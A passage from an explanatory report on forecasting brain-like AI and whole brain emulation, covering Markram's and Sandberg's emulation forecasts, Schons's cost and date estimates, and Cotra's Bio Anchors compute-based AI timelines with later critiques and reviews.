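People who replied to Byrnes online raised several good objections. One was that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex without finding its algorithm, so there is little reason to expect them to find it soon. Byrnes concedes that dozens of theories about the cortex's six layers contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations, but he answers that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof could still be short.

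That shows a long search doesn't prove the answer is complicated. But it gives no reason to expect the answer within 25 years. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has been open since 1859. Byrnes supports his dates mainly by noting how quickly AI can change. The first modern language models appeared around 2018, and GPT-4 followed in 2023. But those five years began after someone had found the right design, and his forecast also has to include the time to find one.

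Other replies questioned whether the cortex has a secret that AI lacks. Brains may not use backpropagation as engineers do, so researchers might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in its biological form. One commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Another, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that language models and the cortex do broadly the same thing, which is to build a predictive model of the world. On that view, the main thing AI lacks is an equivalent of the older brain regions that Byrnes describes as steering the cortex, and engineers could add one to existing models.

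*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a family tree of AI methods to consider how different a new kind of AI would have to be from current ones. All chatbots are close relatives in this tree. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. It might therefore share a recent ancestor with language models and reuse much of what engineers have learned from them.

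Byrnes's claim about imitation has also weakened. Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which lets the models find solutions that no person wrote down. Artificial networks have also invented a simple language. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, simulated agents given tasks that required cooperation developed symbols they could combine, without seeing any human language. The point about absorbing months of unfamiliar knowledge is harder to answer, because a model's connections usually stay fixed while people use it.

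Byrnes's prediction that small teams could train such an AI depends on how much computing the brain's learning requires. He allows about one FLOP per second for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known online as davidad, allows about 1,000 per synapse. Dalrymple accepts that slow chemical processes inside a neuron may not matter to its next spike, but argues that they do matter to learning, which is also slow. Both use 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or roughly ten years, as the training time.

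| | FLOP/s per synapse | Total FLOPs | Time on ten H100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1 | 3 × 10²² | about 5 weeks |
| Dalrymple | 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | about 95 years |

The last column assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each H100, a processor that AI companies use in large numbers. A university laboratory could afford ten of them. If Dalrymple is right, only an organisation with a large data centre could do the training in a reasonable time.

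The claim that little further work would be needed is also uncertain, because language models have improved through years of refinement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes lists three estimates, which imply that better algorithms have halved the computing needed to reach a given performance every six to eight months. He thinks these figures are somewhat misleading, and that to the extent they are right, they reflect language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing. A brain-like AI might still need a long series of refinements, and nobody can know before building one.

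Byrnes's argument is hard to test further, partly because he withholds some of it. When asked how the brain's predictive learning works, he answered that he didn't completely know and that the details might be dangerous to publish. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a brain-like AI safe, and he hopes the researchers trying to build one keep failing for now.

### Using brain maps to improve AI

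IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) map of mouse cortex to improve machine learning. The plan was to find the cortex's algorithms in its wiring and activity, then use them to build better software.

So far the programme has done much more for neuroscience than for AI. In a related project, Zhe Li and colleagues (2019) used recordings of brain activity, rather than the wiring map, to train an image-recognition network to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. The network then classified noisy images more accurately. Researchers have also used the mouse wiring as a starting point for small networks that make decisions. Neither approach has become a standard way to build large AI systems. Deep learning has helped neuroscience by making it possible to trace the neurons and predict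 how they respond to new videos.

It is too early to call this a failure, since the main results came out only in 2025 and proofreaders have checked little of the wiring. But the sample may also be poorly suited to finding a learning algorithm. If Byrnes is right that the cortex starts out nearly random, much of its detailed wiring reflects what one mouse experienced, and a single map can't show the rule that produced that wiring.

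In a 2023 journal article calling for more research combining neuroscience and AI, Zador and his colleagues propose starting from behaviour instead. Their "embodied Turing test" would require an artificial animal to match a real one at dealing with the physical world. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, for example. They chose such skills because animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve them, while language and chess are recent. The test would reward designs with good innate structure, which Zador also emphasises in his work on the genomic bottleneck. However, an engineer could build an animal that passes without using neuroscience, so success wouldn't show that brain research was necessary.

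Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, the organisation that launched E11 Bio, argues that brain maps could still guide AI. He thinks that AI researchers have neglected the goals that evolution built into the brain. A language model begins with one simple objective, predicting the next word. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Kording, he suggested that the brain trains itself on many objectives, which differ between regions and change as an animal grows up.

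Maps should be more useful for finding those objectives than for finding the cortex's learning rule, because the circuits that produce drives and rewards are largely innate and so should be similar in every healthy animal. These circuits are also intricate. Byrnes compares one brainstem region to a switchboard, with many tiny groups of cells that each trigger a different reaction. Older experiments stimulated the whole region, activating all of these groups at once. A map that showed each group's inputs and outputs and labeled its molecules would give researchers specific circuits to test in living animals. Jonas and Kording lacked such guidance when they tried to find the purpose of a transistor.

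## When brain emulation has been forecast to arrive

The deadline has already passed for one of the best-known forecasts by people who would rather copy a brain than extract its principles. In a 2009 TED talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a human brain in a computer and that "we can do it within 10 years." According to a transcript of the documentary *In Silico* from Film Platform (2024), he promised that a hologram would address TED a decade later if the work succeeded.

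### Markram's ten years

Markram led the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The project began in 2005 as an effort to simulate a rodent's brain with unusually detailed model neurons. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. Markram challenged the claim in an open letter to IBM, according to *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010). Modha's model had far more neurons than Markram's, but its neurons were much simpler.

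Markram also founded the Human Brain Project. In January 2013, after a two-year contest, the European Commission chose it as one of two research programmes to receive about a billion euros each. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that many neuroscientists were in uproar, partly because other research funding was scarce. The project ended up with €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

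In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more added their names later. They thought the project was too narrow and badly run, and objected that its leaders had cut research on cognition from the core plan. They threatened a boycott unless the Commission arranged an independent review. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and in 2015 the project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee to which Markram belonged. The project then focused more on shared tools for researchers than on simulating a whole human brain.

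Later in 2015 Markram and his colleagues published their simulation of a piece of a young rat's cortex in the journal *Cell*. The piece measured about 0.3 cubic millimetres and contained roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had mapped its actual wiring, so the team placed digital neurons at realistic densities and used rules to decide where their branches would form synapses. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons as the simulation. Blue Brain later modelled 4.2 million rat neurons, which is still about one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

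By the time the Human Brain Project ended in 2023, its researchers had produced more than 3,000 publications and over 160 free digital tools, according to Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion*. EBRAINS, the project's online collection of brain atlases, data and simulation software, still operates. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) assessed the project's ten years for the European Commission. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* states in its headline that the project "significantly advanced neuroscience," but EBRAINS is not a neutral party.

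When Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, its final goal was a model of a whole mouse brain, built from what researchers know and can infer. EPFL's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* uses "mission accomplished" to mean that the project had overcome most of the major obstacles to reconstructing model mouse brains semi-automatically. That is much less than Markram promised at TED. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, one respondent cited the Human Brain Project's failure to reach its ambitious goals as a reason to doubt that emulation will come soon.

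Markram's forecast failed completely by his own standard of biological detail. Receiving the full billion euros would not have changed that, because in 2019 nobody had finished mapping even a fly's brain. On a very generous reading, he was only about five years late, since the Fudan University team ran its model of 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time in 2024. But the model's wiring was largely guesswork, and each neuron had an average of only 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

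### Sandberg's forecast

Anders Sandberg, who had written a roadmap for brain emulation with Nick Bostrom in 2008, later tried to express the uncertainty in numbers. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the date as the result of several uncertain quantities. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. Each run of Sandberg's model follows these steps:

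1. Pick the level of detail an emulation needs. The average is a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour. This level determines the computing power required.
2. Pick a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Pick a curve for how much computing a dollar will buy in future. The curves fit past data and eventually level off. Computing is ready in the year when the budget buys enough power.
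4. Pick a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning whole brains to begin.
5. Add a delay for scanning to succeed, typically about 10 years.
6. To the same starting year, add a separate and much more variable delay for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T = max(T computing, T scanning, T neuroscience)

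The table below shows five runs. The dates are invented for illustration and don't come from Sandberg.

| Run | Computing | Scanning | Neuroscience | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | 2038 | 2052 | 2052 |
| 2 | 2071 | 2049 | 2044 | 2071 |
| 3 | 2039 | 2058 | 2051 | 2058 |
| 4 | never | 2040 | 2066 | never |
| 5 | 2062 | 2036 | 2047 | 2062 |

In this example, scanning is ready by 2040 in three of the five runs, but no emulation arrives before 2052. A forecaster who considers only the fastest-moving technology will therefore be too optimistic. Emulation arrives before 2060 in two runs, which is 40% of all five runs but half of the four in which it ever arrives.

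Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% of the dates were before 2040. But in 20% of all runs, computers never became powerful enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 was about 40%. That figure doesn't account for the possibility that emulation is impossible for some other reason, which Sandberg didn't try to estimate.

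The results depend heavily on the curve for computing prices, as the three versions in his paper show:

| Computing prices | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data set, levelling off | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Newer data set, levelling off | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| Newer data set, exponential growth without limit | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

*Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objects that in the version with the 2059 median, the cost of computing stops falling by about 2040. Sandberg's exponential version removes this floor, but its median is 51 years later because a pure exponential fits the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

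*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND survey (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes a roughly 50% probability of emulation by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap. The figure almost certainly comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper instead. The first versions of that paper gave a median of 2059, which became 2064 only when Sandberg switched to newer data on computing. Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND survey and people checked the facts, so a model may have made the mistake and the reviewers missed it. Anyone who repeats the figure should include Sandberg's condition, "if it ever arrives."

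Computing was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Which one comes last affects how much warning people get. If computing is last, researchers will be able to emulate small animals years before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, a field that has looked stagnant for decades could suddenly succeed, at a time when anyone can already buy enough computing power to run many emulations at once.

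Sandberg wrote that readers should take his predictions "with a great deal of salt," since the model mostly combines his own guesses. He thought the neuroscience delay was the hardest to estimate. Forecasters normally look at how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects are similar until the problem is nearly solved.

### Insects, mice and people

Schons gave the most detailed current dates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* in October 2025 and repeated most of them the next year. They are his own estimates rather than a joint forecast by the team behind the brain emulation report.

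| Brain | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | Conservative date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or larval fish | 2028 to 2033 | about $100 million | none given |
| Mouse | mid-2030s | about $1 billion | mid-2040s to mid-2050s |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | late 2060s to late 2090s |

Each date depends on earlier success with smaller brains, and Schons says the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much. His optimistic budget for a human also assumes that mapping gets cheaper. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, even if software does nearly all the proofreading.

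The insect is the best test because researchers can collect almost as much data from small brains as they want. Schons's plan allocates $25 million to record the activity of 50 whole brains and $50 million to map the wiring of the same animals. The rest pays for an initial map, a virtual body, experiments on neuromodulation and a reserve.

This budget is almost certainly too low. It allows $1 million per map, or about $7 for each of a fly's 140,000 neurons. At the recent cost of about $100 per neuron, the 50 maps would cost $700 million. Schons also lists experiments on plasticity and on how neuromodulators interact, but marks their cost as too uncertain to guess. The $100 million therefore leaves out experiments on plasticity, which is the hardest part of turning a wiring map into a working brain model.

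For mice, the main obstacle is recording. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They estimate that the amount of data researchers can record per second has grown about 100-fold since 2008. The best imaging now covers a million neurons about 20 times a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would mean recording 700 times as much data per second, which researchers would achieve around 2050 if growth continues at the same rate.

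Schons's optimistic date for a mouse emulation is about 15 years earlier than that. He therefore has to assume that modellers can predict neurons' activity from their structure, without a complete recording. Researchers would record activity in many small blocks of tissue, map the same blocks and label their molecules, then train an AI model to predict the activity from the map. He compares this to training a speech-recognition program on audio paired with text. One such program, Whisper, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings.

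Some evidence suggests that this could work. In 2021 a team led by Simone Holler-Rickauer found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. But a working model also requires data on how whole neurons respond and how distant regions affect one another. Schons calls the method his most promising option but says it might fail entirely. He would spend $50–100 million over two to ten years to find out, and as far as he knows nobody has started such a project. Until someone does, his mid-2030s date for a mouse remains highly speculative.

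Schons's dates also refer to a generic brain. Modellers would have to combine data from many individuals, so he expects the first emulations to lack any particular person's memories and personality. Uploading a specific person would probably come later than the dates in the table.

### Why human-level AI will probably come first

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares these dates with forecasts for AI. Its author expects human-level AI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and emulation of a human brain in the mid-2040s at the earliest. The author used the language model Claude extensively for rough calculations and writing, and credits the appendices to it.

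The memo argues for this order on the grounds that the best worm model still can't learn, nobody has mapped a mouse brain, and fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Schons's date assumes generous funding and a generic brain, so an emulation that can learn and preserve a personality would probably take even longer.

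The author then asks how long emulation would take if extremely capable AI already existed. Such an AI could trace neurons, proofread maps and design experiments very quickly, but much of the remaining work is physical and has to be done one step at a time.

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature |
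| Test the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Researchers have to scan a brain, emulate it and check its behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The mouse test is necessary because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers later found that they had failed to label an important molecule, they could not scan the same person again.

The author estimates a total of about six months if everything goes very well, and more realistically over a year. The shortest times in the table add up to seven months and the longest to 20. So if human-level AI arrived in 2032 and quickly became good enough to run the work, the first human emulation might follow in 2033 or 2034. The date of emulation would then depend on when AI arrived, reversing the old hope that copying the brain would produce machine intelligence.

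Several of the memo's assumptions are weak:

- **The number of experiments.** Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn the rules by which neurons change. The author estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, and doesn't say which is more likely.
- **The speed of the microscopes.** Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. That figure combines the chemistry of one method with the faster optics of another, and nobody has yet made the two work together at the necessary resolution. With the slower optics, it would take 900,000 microscopes.
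- **The lack of a better way to scan.** The author doubts that even a superintelligent AI could find one, but admits to not having looked very hard.
- **The mouse test.** An emulation with slightly wrong rules of plasticity might behave normally at first and change over months, as a person can on a drug. A test lasting a few months could miss this.

A better scanning method could make the delay shorter than a year. The other three problems would probably make it longer. None of the four gives much reason to expect emulation before human-level AI. The expectation that AI will come first depends on the AI forecast, which the author states without much argument, and on Schons's dates for emulation. If AI progress stalled for several decades, emulation could still come first.

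Emulations would also have trouble competing with other AI. According to the memo, a detailed emulation of one person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors, mainly for their memory, and could run at no more than about five times human speed. Renting 20,000 processors, a middle estimate, would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional.

At roughly $30,000 each, the 20,000 H100s in that estimate would cost $600 million, which is within the budget range in Sandberg's model. If the memo's level of detail is enough, a well-funded project could already buy the computing power. The date depended on computing power in most of Sandberg's runs, so his median of 2064 would no longer be a good guide. The date would instead depend on scanning and neuroscience, for which he had little more than guesses.

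### Whether AI and money could bring the dates forward

Schons's dates may be too late if AI speeds up brain science before reaching human level. Google's PATHFINDER has already made proofreading much faster in one test, and many experts expect software to do nearly all of it within a few years. The method of predicting neural activity from structure also uses machine learning. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* listed AI among the factors that could speed up emulation.

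Schons doubts that these gains will multiply along the whole process, because so much of it involves handling tissue and so many steps depend on earlier ones. A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a project takes 20 years, of which 12 go on analysis and 8 on laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes:

12 ÷ 10 + 8 = 9.2 years

Even if the analysis took no time, the project would take 8 years. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up the laboratory work, for example by running robots or choosing experiments so well that researchers need fewer of them. Schons's argument is convincing for chemical steps that take a fixed time, but weaker for steps that are slow only because few people know how to do them.

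More money could help with those problems. Thousands of scientists at more than 20 institutions worked on the Human Genome Project, whereas OpenWorm listed about 125 contributors after a decade. Schons proposes a "brain fab," a single facility that would record, scan and model brains on an industrial scale. His optimistic budget for a human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, much less than AI companies spend in a year. The memo's author agrees that funding on the scale of AI would bring emulation forward considerably, but thinks it unlikely before human-level AI arrives.

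The timing also depends heavily on how quickly costs fall. Schons estimates that going from a mouse brain to a human brain requires costs to fall roughly a thousandfold. If they halve every two years, as the cost of computing has often done, that takes about 20 years. If they fall as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing once did, it could take less than ten. He leans towards the slower rate because researchers can't genetically modify people or put electrodes throughout their brains as they can with mice.

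The Human Brain Project is a reason to be cautious about how much money would speed up emulation. It spent hundreds of millions of euros, but laboratories competed for the funds in each of its four phases, and much of the work had little to do with emulation. A central facility with one goal might do better, but it would still need time to train people, and the memo's author thinks the field is too small to use a billion dollars quickly. If human-level AI is less than five years away, the author expects extra spending on emulation now to make essentially no difference.

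## Forecasts that derive AI dates from the brain's computing power

The expectation that human-level AI will arrive before brain emulation depends on a separate forecast for AI. One influential method bases that forecast on the brain's computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain does, uses that to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of similar power, and finds the year when somebody could afford it. This method doesn't require a brain map or a theory of how the cortex learns.

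Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would be fast enough to run a humanlike mind. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a long draft report on when they would be cheap enough to train one. The report is usually known as Bio Anchors, after the quantities from biology, such as the brain's computing power, that a forecaster uses to estimate what building AI requires. In her release note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her estimates were "very much in flux."

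Cotra estimated when a project could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, which could be some years before anyone has one. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report, "transformative" means that the model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies were running.

### The cost of training a brain-sized model

Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate that a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She then compared existing AI programs with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. For example, she thought a program that plays the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*. She also compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts. She concluded that an AI would need about ten times as much computing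 as a brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

A large supercomputer could already do that in 2020, but training a model takes far more computation than running it. For a large neural network, Cotra's estimate has this form:

training FLOPs = F × D × H

F is the computation the model does in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. D is the number of examples it must learn from. H is the horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For example, a gambler learns the result of pulling a slot machine's lever in a second, while a company's founder may wait ten years to find out whether a decision was right.

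Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, based on the brain. Judging from existing networks, a model that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters (adjustable values), roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from trends in earlier training runs. According to Alexander, the total training computation comes to about 10³⁰ × H, which implies about 10¹⁴ examples.

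She had no good way to determine H, so she used three ranges:

| Horizon | Range in subjective seconds | In everyday units | Typical training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |

The last column comes from Epoch AI. Alexander gives lower figures of 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶, which match the formula's results at the bottom of each range.

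### A lifetime, evolution and the genome

Cotra's other three anchors treat some part of human biology as the training process. The simplest is a human lifetime. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to mature fully, so the brain's total computation over that time is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so this much computation would have cost only $10 million. GPT-3 had already used about a tenth as much. Cotra thought that companies would probably have built human-level AI already if it were that cheap, and that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She therefore raised this anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOPs, 10,000 times the simple product. Alexander adds that a baby doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped its brain.

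The evolution anchor also includes that earlier work. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²⁰ of them were alive at any moment, each doing 10⁵ FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode worm. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOPs. Larger animals barely affect the total because nearly all animals with neurons are very small.

For the genome anchor, she assumed a model that does as much computing per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. The reasoning resembles Zador's genomic bottleneck, since evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains rather than over the brains themselves. With a long horizon, training such a model would take about 10³³ FLOPs.

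Cotra gave the anchors different weights according to how plausible she found them. Alexander lists these weights:

| Anchor | Median training FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
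| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short and long horizons the opposite way round, with 15% and 20%.

### From computation to a date

All the medians assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Training becomes affordable in the first year t when:

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ C

C is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. S is the largest sum anyone would spend on one training run, P is the number of FLOPs a dollar buys, and A is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. Cotra expected spending to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected computing prices to halve every 2.5 years, and the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years.

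The table below works through the medium-horizon anchor, using 2.5 years for both algorithms and prices. US GDP starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by the 3% a year she assumed.

| Year | Budget | FLOPs per dollar | Algorithm gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 64 | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 1,024 | 4.6 × 10³⁴ |

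The product passes 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2044. Cotra's full model gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its median is later than 2044 partly because it includes the anchors that require more computation and the possibility that none of them is enough. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She thought the model probably overstated the chance of AI arriving very early, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it probably understated the chance of AI arriving by later dates, because researchers would by then have found methods other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

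### Cotra's later dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly build better ones. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research.

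That change also made short horizons more plausible, since code can often be tested quickly. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She expected profitable AI products to attract more money for research, and noted that larger models had kept improving. None of these reasons came from new findings about the brain.

She has since moved her dates earlier. In a later online exchange, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone less demanding than transformative AI. Her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already seemed much too conservative. According to a summary of the January post, she had also given a 10% chance that AI would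 automate nearly all AI research and development by 2026.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He compared Cotra's approach to a forecast nobody would accept, that human-level AI would arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts.

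Yudkowsky presented Moravec's forecast as an earlier example of the same mistake. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky treated the first date as a failed prediction of human-level AI.

That reading is probably unfair to Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the passage was about hardware, and that Moravec seemed to expect AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, checked Moravec's book and found that he expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. That deadline hasn't passed. Still, hardware reached Moravec's threshold years before anyone had software to match, so the brain's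 speed was a poor guide to the date of human-level AI. Cotra's method partly addresses this problem by also estimating how much computation training would take.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla project gives Yudkowsky's objection more support. It showed that developers could get better performance from the same computation by using smaller models and more data. Most people took this as a reason to expect AI sooner. But Cotra had based the size of the AI model in her forecast on the brain, so she took the finding to mean that a model of that size needed more data than she had thought, which pushed her dates later. Her interpretation is wrong if AI doesn't have to be brain-sized.

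Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050. He thought that if existing methods would take until then, researchers would probably find a better approach first.

### The replies

Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, defended giving computing power the most attention in a forecast. He argued that AI progress depends on computation, researchers' work and time, but that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers can keep improving the algorithms. She doubted that programs like the early chatbot ELIZA could ever compete with GPT-3, however much computation they used.

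Christiano offered evidence from chess that supports both views. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. A team with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing, so by that measure hardware mattered more. But better software mattered much more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs gained little from extra computation. The relative importance of algorithms therefore depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking.

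Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021 that he valued Cotra's report more for putting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. Training a brain-sized model with existing methods is an expensive way to build AI, so the date when someone can afford to do it is a reasonable late estimate, even if engineers find a cheaper way. This is a good defence of the method, but it makes the median much less useful. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, pointed out that most readers would look only at the median.

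### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, reviewed the forecast using John Crox's 2025 assessment of a related model. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson had published that model in 2023, adding the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Crox compared both models' assumptions with data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
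|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective computation (the two multiplied) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 is the expected total divided by 1.3.) All the errors were in the same direction, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing, but they didn't account for companies also making their training runs longer.

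Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. She then assumed slower progress for her forecast because the task was less well defined. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been far too low. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become easy.

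Other estimates broadly support the new figure. Byrnes lists three, with some doubts, and they work out to between 2.8× and 4× a year. The table below compares the training computation of individual models with growth of 3.6× a year from GPT-3.

| Model | Year | Estimated training FLOPs | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
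| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | over 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |

The models fall on both sides of the trend, so 3.6× is a reasonable average up to 2025. The last three estimates are less reliable than the others because they come from the chatbot Claude's summary of Epoch AI figures, as quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical reply to the review.

According to the same reply, GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement came from letting models do more computation while they answer a question, which Cotra's formula doesn't include. This is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, according to the reply, but Alexander thinks it was too small to upset a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude.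 This extra computation also has a limit, since at some point it costs more than hiring a person.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. The table below shows why the effect is so large, using a simpler calculation that starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOPs in 2020 and leaves Cotra's anchors unchanged. It assumes constant growth, so its dates differ slightly from those in the worked example.

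| Anchor | Date at 3.6× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

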